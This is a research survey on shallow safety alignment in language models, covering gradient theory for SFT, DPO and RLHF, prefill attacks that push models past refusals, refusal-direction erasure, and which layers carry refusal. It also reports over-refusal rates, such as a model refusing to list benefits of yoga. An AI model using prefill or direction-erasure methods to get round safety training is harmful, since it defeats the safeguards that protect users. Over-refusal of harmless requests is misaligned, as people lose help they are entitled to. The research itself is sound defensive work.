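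$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

When SFT trains a model to produce a token that it already gives probability $p$, that token's logit gets a gradient of size $1-p$. A refusal's first word with a probability of 0.1 gets a gradient of 0.9, while a later word with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.01. The argument also covers DPO, which has the same per-token gradients multiplied by a weight that applies to the whole pair of replies. The paper shows by induction that late predictions stay close to the base model's throughout training if they start out confident and each update changes them only slightly.

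The two accounts fit together. A base model that reliably continues what it has begun will seldom switch to a refusal after a compliant opening, which is the condition for an early harm horizon. The Fisher term in Young's bound also shrinks when the model is confident, because a nearly certain prediction is hard to change. RLHF gradients should therefore also be small at positions where the model is confident, although Lyu and colleagues do not analyse the RLHF loss.

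### Are later tokens predictable enough?

Lyu and colleagues checked their assumption on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In both kinds of reply, the base models' average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off near 0.5, but the theorem requires it to be near 1.

At $\epsilon=0.01$ the bound is about $0.14\,C$. At $\epsilon=0.5$ it is $2C$, which has no effect, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits has length at most $\sqrt2$. The simpler measure gives a similar result. A token with probability 0.5 gets a push of 0.5, just over half the push on a first word with probability 0.1.

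The paper says the measurements support a "soft" version of the assumption. It notes that 0.5 is high for a single token in open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing. This is a fair defence of the claim about behaviour, since a model can be very likely to continue refusing even when no particular next word is very likely. But it does not justify the bound, because SFT and DPO train on exact tokens. Razin and colleagues also remark that language models do not produce near-deterministic outputs except in extreme cases.

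The argument is weaker still for long responses, because the small gradients at many later tokens may together outweigh the large ones at the opening. The bound applies to each token, and a 300-token refusal has 295 tokens after the fifth. If each of those had a probability of 0.99, their gradients would total 2.95, compared with 4.5 for five opening tokens at 0.1. If each had a probability of 0.5, the total would be about 148. These totals are upper limits, because gradients at different positions can partly cancel.

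An average of 0.5 may also come from a mixture of near-certain tokens and very uncertain ones. Work on training reasoning models suggests that such differences matter. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that keeps only the gradients from the tokens where the model is least certain. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), which ranks tokens by the entropy of the model's attention, found that higher-entropy tokens often contributed strongly, but that useful gradient came from the whole range. Neither result concerns refusals, but they suggest that a token's place in the reply is only a rough guide to how much a model can learn from it.

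The contexts missing from SFT on refusals may matter more than the size of its gradients. Every context in that training is a harmful request followed by part of a refusal, so the model never practises what to do after an answer has opened harmfully. More training of the same kind evidently did not make Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety behaviour deep. Lyu and colleagues gave the model further SFT on ordinary refusals, mixed with harmless instructions. When they then supplied 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued without a standard refusal phrase 75.3% of the time. They searched the next 50 tokens for such phrases, which is a looser test than having a model grade the harm.

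### Which result covers which method

Young's gradient theorem applies to the reward part of RLHF, where the model trains on replies it has just generated. Young presents the analysis as covering DPO too, but the theorem doesn't carry over directly. As Lambert notes, DPO does not generate replies during training. It uses fixed pairs, and its gradient is

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big]$$

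in the same notation as the DPO loss. A single weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, multiplies every token in the pair. DPO pushes down the 200th token of a harmful reply even if the first word had already settled the harm.

DPO is linked to Young's analysis because it has the same optimum as RLHF. With harm as a negative reward, Rafailov and colleagues weight each reply's base probability by $\exp(-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y))$. If the first $k$ tokens determine the harm, this weight is the same for every way of finishing the reply, so the optimal model's predictions after token $k$ match the base model's exactly. This holds for any $\lambda$, but it describes only where training would end if it could set every probability freely, not the gradients along the way.

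The analysis by Lyu and colleagues covers SFT and DPO directly, but rejected replies complicate the DPO case. As SFT raises a token's probability $p$, the push $1-p$ shrinks. DPO lowers the probabilities of rejected tokens, so the push on them can grow. For example, if a harmful token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the push on its logit rises from 0.01 to 0.1, before accounting for the pair's overall weight.

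The theorem limits this growth by capping the learning rate at a value inversely proportional to the number of training steps, which limits the total change in the weights. The conclusion that late predictions barely change therefore follows partly from an assumption that the weights don't change much.

### Shared weights

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training on earlier positions can also change behaviour at later ones. Young's theorem therefore doesn't show that later behaviour stays fixed, even though later positions receive no gradient.

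In an appendix, Young considers a model whose positions share weights. The total gradient from all positions determines how the weights change, so the aligned model can differ from the base model even beyond the harm horizon, where the harm is already settled. Young argues that these later differences don't affect safety because they have zero covariance with expected harm. But expected harm is constant once the harm is settled, so the covariance would be zero whatever the model did next. This does not show that the aligned model is no more likely than the base model to stop after a harmful opening.

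Researchers could test this by measuring, beyond the horizon, both how much the aligned model's output differs from the base model's and how much probability each model gives to words that begin a recovery, such as an apology. According to the appendix, the outputs may differ, but the probabilities will be about the same.

*ShallowDefend* gives an example of later behaviour changing without any gradient from later tokens. Its models record a decision before replying. In one version of the training, only the tokens up to the decision contributed to the gradient, but the replies still became more robust to attack, though the models also refused somewhat more harmless requests. The decision is already in the model's context when it writes the reply, so shared weights may not be the main reason for the change. In the paper's tests, forcing a decision to refuse produced a safe reply every time,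 even before training.

The same paper supports the core of Young's account. One of its two rewards depends only on whether the recorded decision is correct and whether any reply follows it, so the harm horizon is close to the decision by design. The theory would therefore predict the peak in divergence observed there.

### Weak pressure and separate parameters

Young also derives that the per-token KL divergence from the base model is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$, so it should be small wherever the harm information $I_t$ is small. This would explain the measured KL curve, but the derivation assumes that $\lambda$ is small and that each position has its own parameters.

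Serious safety training is unlikely to be in the small-$\lambda$ range. If each reply is either harmful or not, the shared optimum multiplies the odds of a harmful reply by $e^{-\lambda}$. If we treat all the HEx-PHI requests as a single prompt, reducing the Llama-2-7B base model's rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 1% would require a $\lambda$ of about 5.4. An approximation that keeps only the lowest power of $\lambda$ is unreliable at that value.

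Suppose the base model avoids harm after half of its compliant openings, as in the bottom row of the table. At the same strength, $\lambda=5.4$, the model at the shared optimum would go on to produce harm after fewer than 0.5% of them. The best solution to the standard objective is therefore deep when the opening does not determine whether the response is harmful. Young's claim that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality" holds only when the opening does determine this. In other cases, a model is shallow because training stopped short of the optimum, and a likely reason is that it had too few compliant openings to learn from.

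### Does the opening settle the harm?

When a blunt request gets either a stock refusal or a full answer, the opening of the reply probably determines most of the harm. Its role is less clear in other cases, because a reply can start with general background and become dangerous only when it gives specifics, or start by complying and then leave out whatever would have made it useful.

Training rewards can depend on what appears late in a reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, which falls with the severity of any violation in the final answer. Two replies to a dual-use question about laboratory biology, for example, can share a first paragraph but earn very different rewards depending on how much operational detail follows. Young's theorem then predicts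 a gradient at those later positions, so the theory gives no reason to expect every form of reinforcement learning for safety to be equally shallow.

Preference data also suggest that information about which reply is preferred declines gradually over the length of a reply, with no sharp cutoff. In the truncation experiments by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, average test accuracy on the UltraFeedback data was 88% with full replies, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth. Guessing would give 50%, so the first tenth gave about half the improvement over chance. But these labels concern qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and harm may be easier to recognise early.

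A model that has started to refuse may not keep refusing if someone edits its reply. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and let Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it continue. By their phrase-matching test, each model failed in more than 75% of cases to return to refusing. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce such text, so a harm horizon can hold during training and fail once users can edit the model's reply.

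Young acknowledges several other limits. The analysis treats one prompt at a time, but different prompts can have different horizons. A learned reward model may have its own artificial horizon if it scores replies mostly by their openings. In a conversation, a later turn can undo or extend what an earlier reply began.

### Do later predictions stay put under DPO?

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) offer a fairly direct test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They took versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose built-in refusals others had removed, and trained them with standard DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. They compared the probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies before and after training. Standard DPO lowered the log-probability of tokens between positions 20 and 100 by an average of 3.3, making a typical token about 27 times less likely. Training had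 therefore clearly changed the models' later predictions.

A model that gives one harmful wording a low probability might still express the same content differently, so the prefill results are better evidence about behaviour. Given the start of a harmful answer, the models continued harmfully 82% to 89% of the time before training and 34% to 60% of the time after standard DPO. If DPO had affected only the choice of opening, these rates should hardly have changed. A plausible reason for the drop is that DPO's rejected replies include contexts from the middle of a harmful answer, which SFT on refusals lacks.

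Kumar and colleagues also changed the training schedule while keeping the DPO loss. They presented easier pairs first and replaced the reference model with the newly trained one between stages. The average drop in log-probability between positions 20 and 100 grew to 9.0, and harmful continuations after a prefill fell to between 15% and 29%. Updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point, so the objective differed slightly from the standard one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that the form of the loss alone determines how deep safety can go. Young's own remedy does change the objective, by adding a penalty for failing to recover after a harmful opening.

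The two theories are most convincing as explanations of why training favours the opening of a response. They do not show that behaviour later in the response must stay as it was in the base model, and there is good evidence that DPO can change it.

### Why the theorems say nothing about layers

Both papers break the gradient down by token position but not by layer. In Young's formula, $\theta$ stands for all the weights, so each token's contribution includes entries for every layer. These entries are all zero when token 100 contributes nothing, but a large contribution from token 1 could come mainly from layer 3, mainly from layer 30, or from all the layers.

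Harm information depends only on the model's output probabilities and the harm function, so two networks with identical output probabilities would have the same harm information at every position and the same harm horizon, even if one detected harmful requests in its early layers and the other in its late layers. Lyu and colleagues likewise use a single constant $C$ to represent the whole network below the logits.

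Young conjectures that harmful representations might appear at particular layers and that a "representation horizon" might be related to the harm horizon.

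## Which layers of the network carry refusal?

Most experiments on refusal point to layers between about a quarter and two-thirds of the way up the network, so it does not seem to sit mainly in the first few layers of the models tested. One method does point to layers near the bottom, and no one has found exact boundaries that stay the same when the test prompts change.

The experiments disagree partly because they measure different things. Researchers have copied layers from one model to another, removed them, rescaled them and traced signals through them. Most of the papers number layers from 0, so the last layer of a 32-layer model is layer 31.

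### Copying weights from an aligned model

Weight transplantation is the most direct way to find out which changes from safety training matter. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) used two pairs of models, each consisting of a safety-trained model and one with the same architecture but no safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and checked whether the hybrid began to refuse. They used only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered, with up to 30 from each of three benchmarks.

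The models in the first pair, RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each have 28 layers. Those in the second, a safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its counterpart, each have 32. The three figures in each cell are refusals on the TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench benchmarks. The last column gives results from a larger check on the first pair.

| Weights copied | DeepSeek pair, refusals out of 30 | Llama pair, refusals out of 30 | DeepSeek pair, refusals out of 100 |
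|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Middle five layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| First half | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 | 24 |
| Second half | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 | 44 |
| All attention weights | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 8 |
| All feed-forward weights | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 | 61 |

The first five layers carried over refusal on at most 3 of 30 prompts. But in the Llama pair, the middle five and the last five carried it over on none, and in the 100-prompt check, all three groups carried it over on 8. The result for the first five layers may therefore mainly show that five layers are too few to carry over much refusal, wherever they come from.

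A second experiment gives better evidence that the early layers do not carry refusal. Zong and colleagues divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers and added them to the hybrid one block at a time, always choosing the block that raised refusals most. On the 100 prompts, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six. They added layers 0–3 last, which lowered the count to 61. The hybrid could therefore refuse most of the prompts without safety training's changes to the feed-forward weights in the first four layers.

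The search chose layers 8–11 first for every benchmark in both pairs, six cases in total. Zong and colleagues call these layers mid-network, although they are in the lower half of both models, about a quarter to two-fifths of the way up.

The six matching results are weaker evidence than they appear. The first choice is the block that works best alone, and two of the six choices were ties, which the team broke by counting replies that were safe but not refusals. In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 produced only three refusals across 90 prompts, and the other blocks together produced one. In the 100-prompt check, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals, only two more than layers 20–23.

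The broader location also differed between the two pairs, with most of the transferable refusal in the first half of the Llama model and in the second half of the DeepSeek-based one. The models differ in both architecture and training, so either could be the reason.

Feed-forward weights carried more refusal than attention weights, with 61 refusals against 8 in the larger check. Some of that gap may be due to size, since Llama-3.1-8B has about four times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the DeepSeek-based hybrid refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts.

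Copying two blocks together can produce fewer refusals than copying either one alone. Copying the feed-forward weights of layer 8 alone into the DeepSeek model produced 6 refusals on AdvBench, and layer 9 alone produced 5, but the two together produced 2. One possible reason is that a copied layer receives activations from layers that did not go through the same training.

Neither aligned model is a commercial product trained with RLHF or DPO. RealSafe's developers trained it on about 15,000 examples. About two-thirds were direct harmful requests, and the rest were attempts to get around refusals. The Llama model's name, saferlhf_ultra_sft, suggests it was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

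Transplantation is also limited to detecting differences between the two models. If the early layers had already learned to recognise dangerous content during pretraining, both models would have that ability, and copying those layers would add nothing.

### Removing layers

Removing layers tests what a model needs in order to refuse, including abilities it gained in pretraining. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, removed runs of consecutive layers from four aligned models. For each of 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, they looked for runs whose removal led the model to give a harmful answer, then counted how often each layer appeared in those runs.

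The early layers mattered most for refusal. The top three were layers 4–6 in Llama-2-7B, and the top five were layers 2–6 in Mistral-7B. The team concluded that almost none of the later layers help defend against plainly worded harmful requests.

This is the best evidence that refusal is shallow in the layer sense, but the result has another possible explanation. Every later layer works on what the early layers produce. Removing layers 4–6 might stop the model from recognising a request as harmful, and it would then answer even if the decision to refuse normally happens at layer 15. The experiment shows that refusal depends on the early layers, but it can't show that the later ones are unnecessary. The method can also pick out layers that are merely next to important ones, because it could remove a block of consecutive layers as large as half the model.

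Zhao and colleagues used the result to build a defence. They retrained layers 4–6 of Llama-2-7B, and also layers 13–15 because those seemed to contribute little to refusal. The success rate of five kinds of attack fell to nearly zero. Since they retrained both groups at once, this doesn't show that the early layers were the right place to intervene.

### Rescaling layers, and a failed reproduction

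A gentler approach keeps every layer but strengthens or weakens some of them. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used it to argue that a small group of consecutive middle layers distinguishes malicious requests from normal ones.

The method first compares the activations that different requests produce at the last token of the prompt. In the lowest layers, two harmless requests look about as similar to each other as a harmless and a harmful one do. In the middle layers the two kinds of pair begin to differ, and in higher layers the difference levels off. The method then uses over-refusal to find exact boundaries. It multiplies the weights in a range of layers by a constant and counts how many of 731 harmless requests the model refuses. These requests contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a computer process. If scaling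 up one more layer increases the refusals, that layer counts as part of the safety region.

In seminar slides on the paper, Baek lists the resulting ranges as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 6–11 in Gemma-2B-it and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. Baek also describes a comparison with pretrained models, which suggested that the gap between harmful and harmless requests comes from alignment training. That comparison left out Phi-3, whose developer had not released a pretrained version.

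Li and colleagues repeated both stages on the same four models in February 2026. The first stage replicated well. With the original harmful requests and with each of nine new sets, the gap opened and levelled off at similar layers.

The team could not reproduce the second stage. The code for identifying refusals was not available, so they tried both keyword matching and a GPT-4 judge. The GPT-4 judge agreed closely with a human rater (Cohen's kappa was at least 0.88 for every model, where 1 is perfect agreement), but neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama-2 model. For Llama-3, the number of refusals used to find the upper boundary also did not match, and for Phi-3 the boundary seemed to fall at the last layer.

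Changing the harmless requests also moved the upper boundary. Across three sets of requests, refusals in Llama-2 peaked when the scaled range ended at layers 16, 20, 24 or 29. In Llama-3, the peaks came at layers 13, 16 and 28. Gemma's curve on the original requests was too smooth to give a boundary, and Phi-3 showed no clear boundary on the two new sets. The original claim about the upper boundary's location therefore failed. The team didn't test the claim about the lower boundary, which they kept fixed at its published value.

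The two results are compatible. A model's representations of harmful and harmless requests start to differ in its middle layers, but that does not mean a sharply bounded group of layers controls refusal.

Which layers carry refusal also depends on the language of the request. In *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) scaled one layer at a time up and down and measured the difference in the number of safe replies to harmful requests. They used 36,000 requests in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference peaked at layer 8 in many languages, which fits the transplant results for that architecture, but it also peaked at layers 12–14 for Japanese and Korean, and at layers 18–19 and 29 for Dutch. In all four models they tested, the second and third most sensitive layers had a substantial effect compared with the first.

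### Do different datasets lead to the same weights?

Li and colleagues also tested three methods that look for safety in units smaller than a layer. If a model has a fixed safety region, a method should find nearly the same region whichever harmful requests researchers use to look for it. The team ran each method on ten datasets and measured the overlap by intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|R_0\cap R_1\cap\dots\cap R_9|}{|R_0\cup R_1\cup\dots\cup R_9|}$$

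Here $R_i$ is the region found with dataset $i$. The numerator is the number of units that appear in all ten regions, and the denominator is the number that appear in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

| What the method selects | IoU across ten datasets | IoU after removing units also important for harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single weights, scored by effect on the loss (SNIP) | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
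| Single weights, scored by effect on the output (Wanda) | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Neurons (SafeNeuron) | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| Weights in small add-on matrices (NLSR) | 0.39–0.45, and 0.01 for one Mistral model | 0.001–0.09 |

Most of the scores fall between 0.28 and 0.72, which the team calls low to moderate. In the last column, much of the overlap comes from units that also matter for ordinary requests. Some sharing is expected, because a model has to process a request's meaning before it can refuse, but this sharing makes a separate safety region harder to find.

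Nine of the ten datasets for each method came from a single source, which may have made the regions look more stable than they are. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding one more dataset from that source lowered the final overlap by only 3.3%, while adding the dataset from a different source last lowered it by 23.7%.

However, a ten-way IoU can be low even when most of each region is shared. If ten regions each contain 100 weights, of which 60 appear in every region and 40 appear in no other, the IoU is $60/(60+10\times40)$, or about 0.13. Random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no ten-way overlap. The top 1% selected by SNIP in Llama-2-7B-Chat had an IoU of 0.29, which means that at least 29% of each region appeared in all ten. The results therefore count against a fixed region with exact boundaries, but they are compatible with a stable core of weights surrounded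 by others that vary with the harmful content.

Li and colleagues suggest several explanations. Safety may depend on different circuits for different inputs, its region may have no sharp boundary, or other neurons may take over when researchers freeze the ones they have identified. The evidence on freezing is mixed. The *Safety Layers* paper found that freezing its safety layers during fine-tuning helped preserve safety. But Wei and colleagues, who proposed the SNIP and Wanda approach for safety in 2024, found that freezing the safety weights they had identified did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

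### A small share of weights can be at any depth

Several teams have estimated that only a small part of a model is critical to safety. Wei and colleagues put it at about 3% of parameters, according to Zong and colleagues. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; SafeNeuron in the table) reports that safety neurons make up less than 1% of parameters and differ between languages. These estimates fit Li and Kim's superficial safety alignment hypothesis, that a small number of neurons can implement safety.

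The percentages depend partly on the cut-off researchers choose. Each method scores a model's units and keeps the highest-scoring ones, and Li and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1% to 9% for SNIP and Wanda. More importantly, the percentages do not show which layers those units are in, so safety could depend on a small share of the model without that share being in the early layers. One per cent of Llama-2-7B is about 67 million weights, which could all fit in a third of one layer or be spread across all 32 layers, with about 2 million in each.

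In the form tested here, SNIP and Wanda can't be used to tell which layers carry refusal, because they select the same percentage of weights from every matrix and so always find safety regions that span the whole network. The regions found with different datasets overlap little, which is a reason to doubt the exact weights selected but has little bearing on whether safety is in early or late layers.

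Zhao, Zhang and colleagues report that safety neurons in the first several layers jointly control safety behaviour, which agrees with the layer-removal results. They also found these neurons mostly in self-attention, whereas the transplants point to the feed-forward weights. Both findings could be true, because the neuron method identifies the parts an aligned model uses when it handles a harmful request, some of which may have come from pretraining, while transplantation identifies the parts that differ between the aligned model and its counterpart. A model could rely on attention to process the request even if safety training had mainly altered its feed-forward weights.

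### The refusal direction

The activations at one position in one layer are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in this space has a large effect on refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each layer $l$, they calculated

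$$r^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}a^{(l)}(x)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}a^{(l)}(x)$$

where $H$ and $S$ are sets of 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and $a^{(l)}(x)$ is the activation at a chosen position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. The result points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one.

The team then picked the direction that worked best in each model. Erasing it from the activations at every layer and token position sharply reduced refusals of 100 harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma-7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous.

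The depth of the best direction varied across the 13 models, from 26% of the way up the layers in Llama-2-70B to 78% in Qwen-72B, with a median of 56%. It varied widely even within the Llama-2 family, where the 13-billion-parameter model's best direction was 65% of the way up. No model's best direction came from the first quarter of the layers. The search excluded the top fifth, because a direction found there might simply represent the first word of a refusal.

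The source layer is where the difference between the two averages gives the most effective control. Earlier layers may have built up that difference gradually, so the source layer is not necessarily where refusal is determined. The experiment that added the direction gives better evidence about the order in which layers contribute. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, adding it at layer 14 was enough to cause refusals, so the layers from there upwards can turn that signal into a written refusal.

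Later evidence complicates the idea of a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

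Erasing the directions revealed a larger difference between them. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete or unsupported requests. Joad and colleagues then decomposed the activations into simpler features and found a core shared by many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to a topic or style. They read all the directions for a given experiment at the same layer, so finding several directions does not show that refusal is spread across several layers.

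### From recognising harm to writing a refusal

A model has to recognise that a request is harmful, decide to refuse it and then write the refusal. These steps could happen in different layers, in which case researchers who measure different steps would get different answers. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that the steps are separate.

Models that recognise a sensitive question can still reply to it very differently. In a companion study, Frank trained simple classifiers to detect politically sensitive questions from the activations of four models. At the best layer, the classifiers were right 94% to 99% of the time, even on topics they had not been trained on. Yet Qwen2.5-7B mostly produced propaganda, while GLM-4-9B usually answered accurately.

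To find what links recognition to refusal, Frank studied attention heads, the parallel units that make up each self-attention module. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them in 36 layers. Frank tested ten with activation patching, swapping one head's activations between a sensitive prompt and a similar harmless one and measuring how likely an ordinary answer became. One head in layer 17 stood out. Frank calls it a "gate" because it seems to start the process that leads to refusal, and uses "amplifiers" for the later heads that strengthen the signal.

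The steps leading to refusal followed a fairly clear order in Qwen3-8B. The signal for sensitive content formed at layers 15–16, just before the gate. The main amplifiers were in layers 22 and 23. Refusal words began to appear among the model's likely outputs at layer 24 and became more common at layers 34–35. These measurements used questions about Chinese politics, few of which Qwen3-8B refused, so the layers could differ for requests such as help with a crime.

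Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B had the same arrangement, with a gate in layer 13 and amplifiers in later layers. When Frank disabled the gate, the contribution fell for five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In a small control experiment on Qwen, disabling the gate suppressed later heads by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for random heads at similar depths.

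The gate does not control refusal by itself. Swapping its activations in Qwen closed only about 1% of the gap between the sensitive and harmless prompts. In Phi, intervening on the gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place, while intervening on ten heads spread over several layers left 8. A similar test on groups of heads in Gemma only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. Feed-forward networks also contributed about 23% of the direct push towards refusal in Qwen, but Frank did not break that 23% down further.

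The evidence for a gate near the middle comes from three fairly small models. Frank's study covers 12 models from six developers, but only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B had the full set of tests. In the other nine, Frank screened for candidate heads without checking whether later heads depended on them. Some candidates were very deep, including one in the last of Qwen2.5-72B's 80 layers. In Llama-3.3-70B, two screening methods identified different heads, one in layer 77 and the other in layer 26.

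Differences between methods can explain much of the disagreement about which layers carry refusal. Results for Llama models with 32 layers are the easiest to compare.

| Experiment | What it measures | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, removing layers | What the model needs in order to refuse | 4–6 in Llama-2-7B |
| *Safety Layers*, scaling a range | What makes the model more or less cautious | 6–14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with boundaries that did not reproduce |
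| Li, Song and colleagues, scaling one layer | How much each layer affects the number of safe replies | 8 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with others in some languages |
| Zong and colleagues, copying weights | Which changes from safety training carry refusal over | 8–11 in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Arditi and colleagues, adding or erasing a direction | Where a single signal best controls refusal | 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

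The lowest layers were identified by removing layers, which disrupts everything above them and so would detect any loss of basic understanding. The highest were identified by searching for a signal ready to be turned into a refusal. An analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by Li, Song and colleagues also suggests that recognition develops in stages. Features active on harmful requests mostly concerned individual words at layer 3, concrete dangerous activities at layer 7, harmful intent and deception at layer 11, and broader types of violation at layer 15.

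This explanation is plausible but unproven, because no one has run all the methods on the same model with the same prompts. Even if someone did, some disagreement would probably remain, given how far the boundaries moved when Li and colleagues changed only the dataset.

The *Safety Layers* comparison and the refusal directions both come from activations recorded before the reply begins, so even a precise map of these layers would not show what happens later in a reply. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the signal that best controls refusal is at layer 14 of 32, yet a few supplied tokens are often enough to get past refusal.

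## Do RLHF, DPO and other methods put safety in different places?

The training method changes how a model computes refusal, but there is no good evidence that RLHF and DPO put refusal at different depths. The most careful comparison of refusal training leaves out RLHF. Another study includes both DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, but examines general preferences instead of refusal.

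### Three ways to train refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: ordinary SFT, reasoning SFT and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). In reasoning SFT, the example replies work through whether a request is harmful before answering it. Like DPO, ORPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It adds a penalty to the SFT loss that depends on the odds the model gives to each reply in the pair. Unlike DPO, it has no reference model, so its loss doesn't compare the model with its starting point.

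The team measured attack success on 2,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak and 420 requests from StrongREJECT, of which 60 were direct and the rest disguised. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the replies. To measure over-refusal, they counted refusal phrases in replies to 250 harmless requests from XSTest that resemble harmful ones.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak, attack success | StrongREJECT, attack success | XSTest, over-refusal |
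|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning SFT | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
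| | Reasoning SFT | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the lowest attack success rates, although its lead over reasoning SFT on StrongREJECT was negligible for Qwen. SFT caused the most over-refusal in all three models. Reasoning SFT reduced over-refusal, but on WildJailbreak it was clearly better than SFT only for Gemma.

ORPO's advantage is hard to interpret because its training data differed from that of the two kinds of SFT. Both kinds of SFT used the same 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. ORPO needs a rejected reply for every prompt, so the team matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original BeaverTails data and obtained 11,179 examples. This set apparently left out the 16,000 harmless prompts, so ORPO may have done better partly because more of its data concerned safety. ORPO also had fewer weight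 updates, about 260 compared with 470, because all three methods ran for three passes in batches of 128.

Attacks succeeded less often against the ORPO models, but these models also lost some ability. On 200 general-knowledge and reasoning questions, the ORPO version of Llama scored 28.5% and the SFT version 35.5%. For Gemma, the scores were about 45% and 53%.

The Qwen results are also harder to interpret because Qwen3-8B had probably been through post-training before the experiment began. Nguyen and colleagues describe all three starting points as base models, but they also call Qwen3-8B a reasoning model and switched its thinking mode on for reasoning SFT and off for the other methods. Earlier post-training would explain why it started out about half as vulnerable to StrongREJECT as the other two models.

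### Which layers each method affects

The team measured how strongly each layer separates harmful from harmless requests by calculating a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of prompts. They divided the direction's length by the average length of that layer's activations, because activations tend to grow in later layers and would otherwise make those layers look more important.

After SFT and ORPO, this ratio peaked in layers 22–27 of 32 in Llama and layers 22–30 of 36 in Qwen, then declined. The ORPO peak is less clear in Llama than in Qwen. These layers are roughly 60% to 85% of the way up, though the paper calls them middle layers. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, the ORPO direction was strongest in the late layers.

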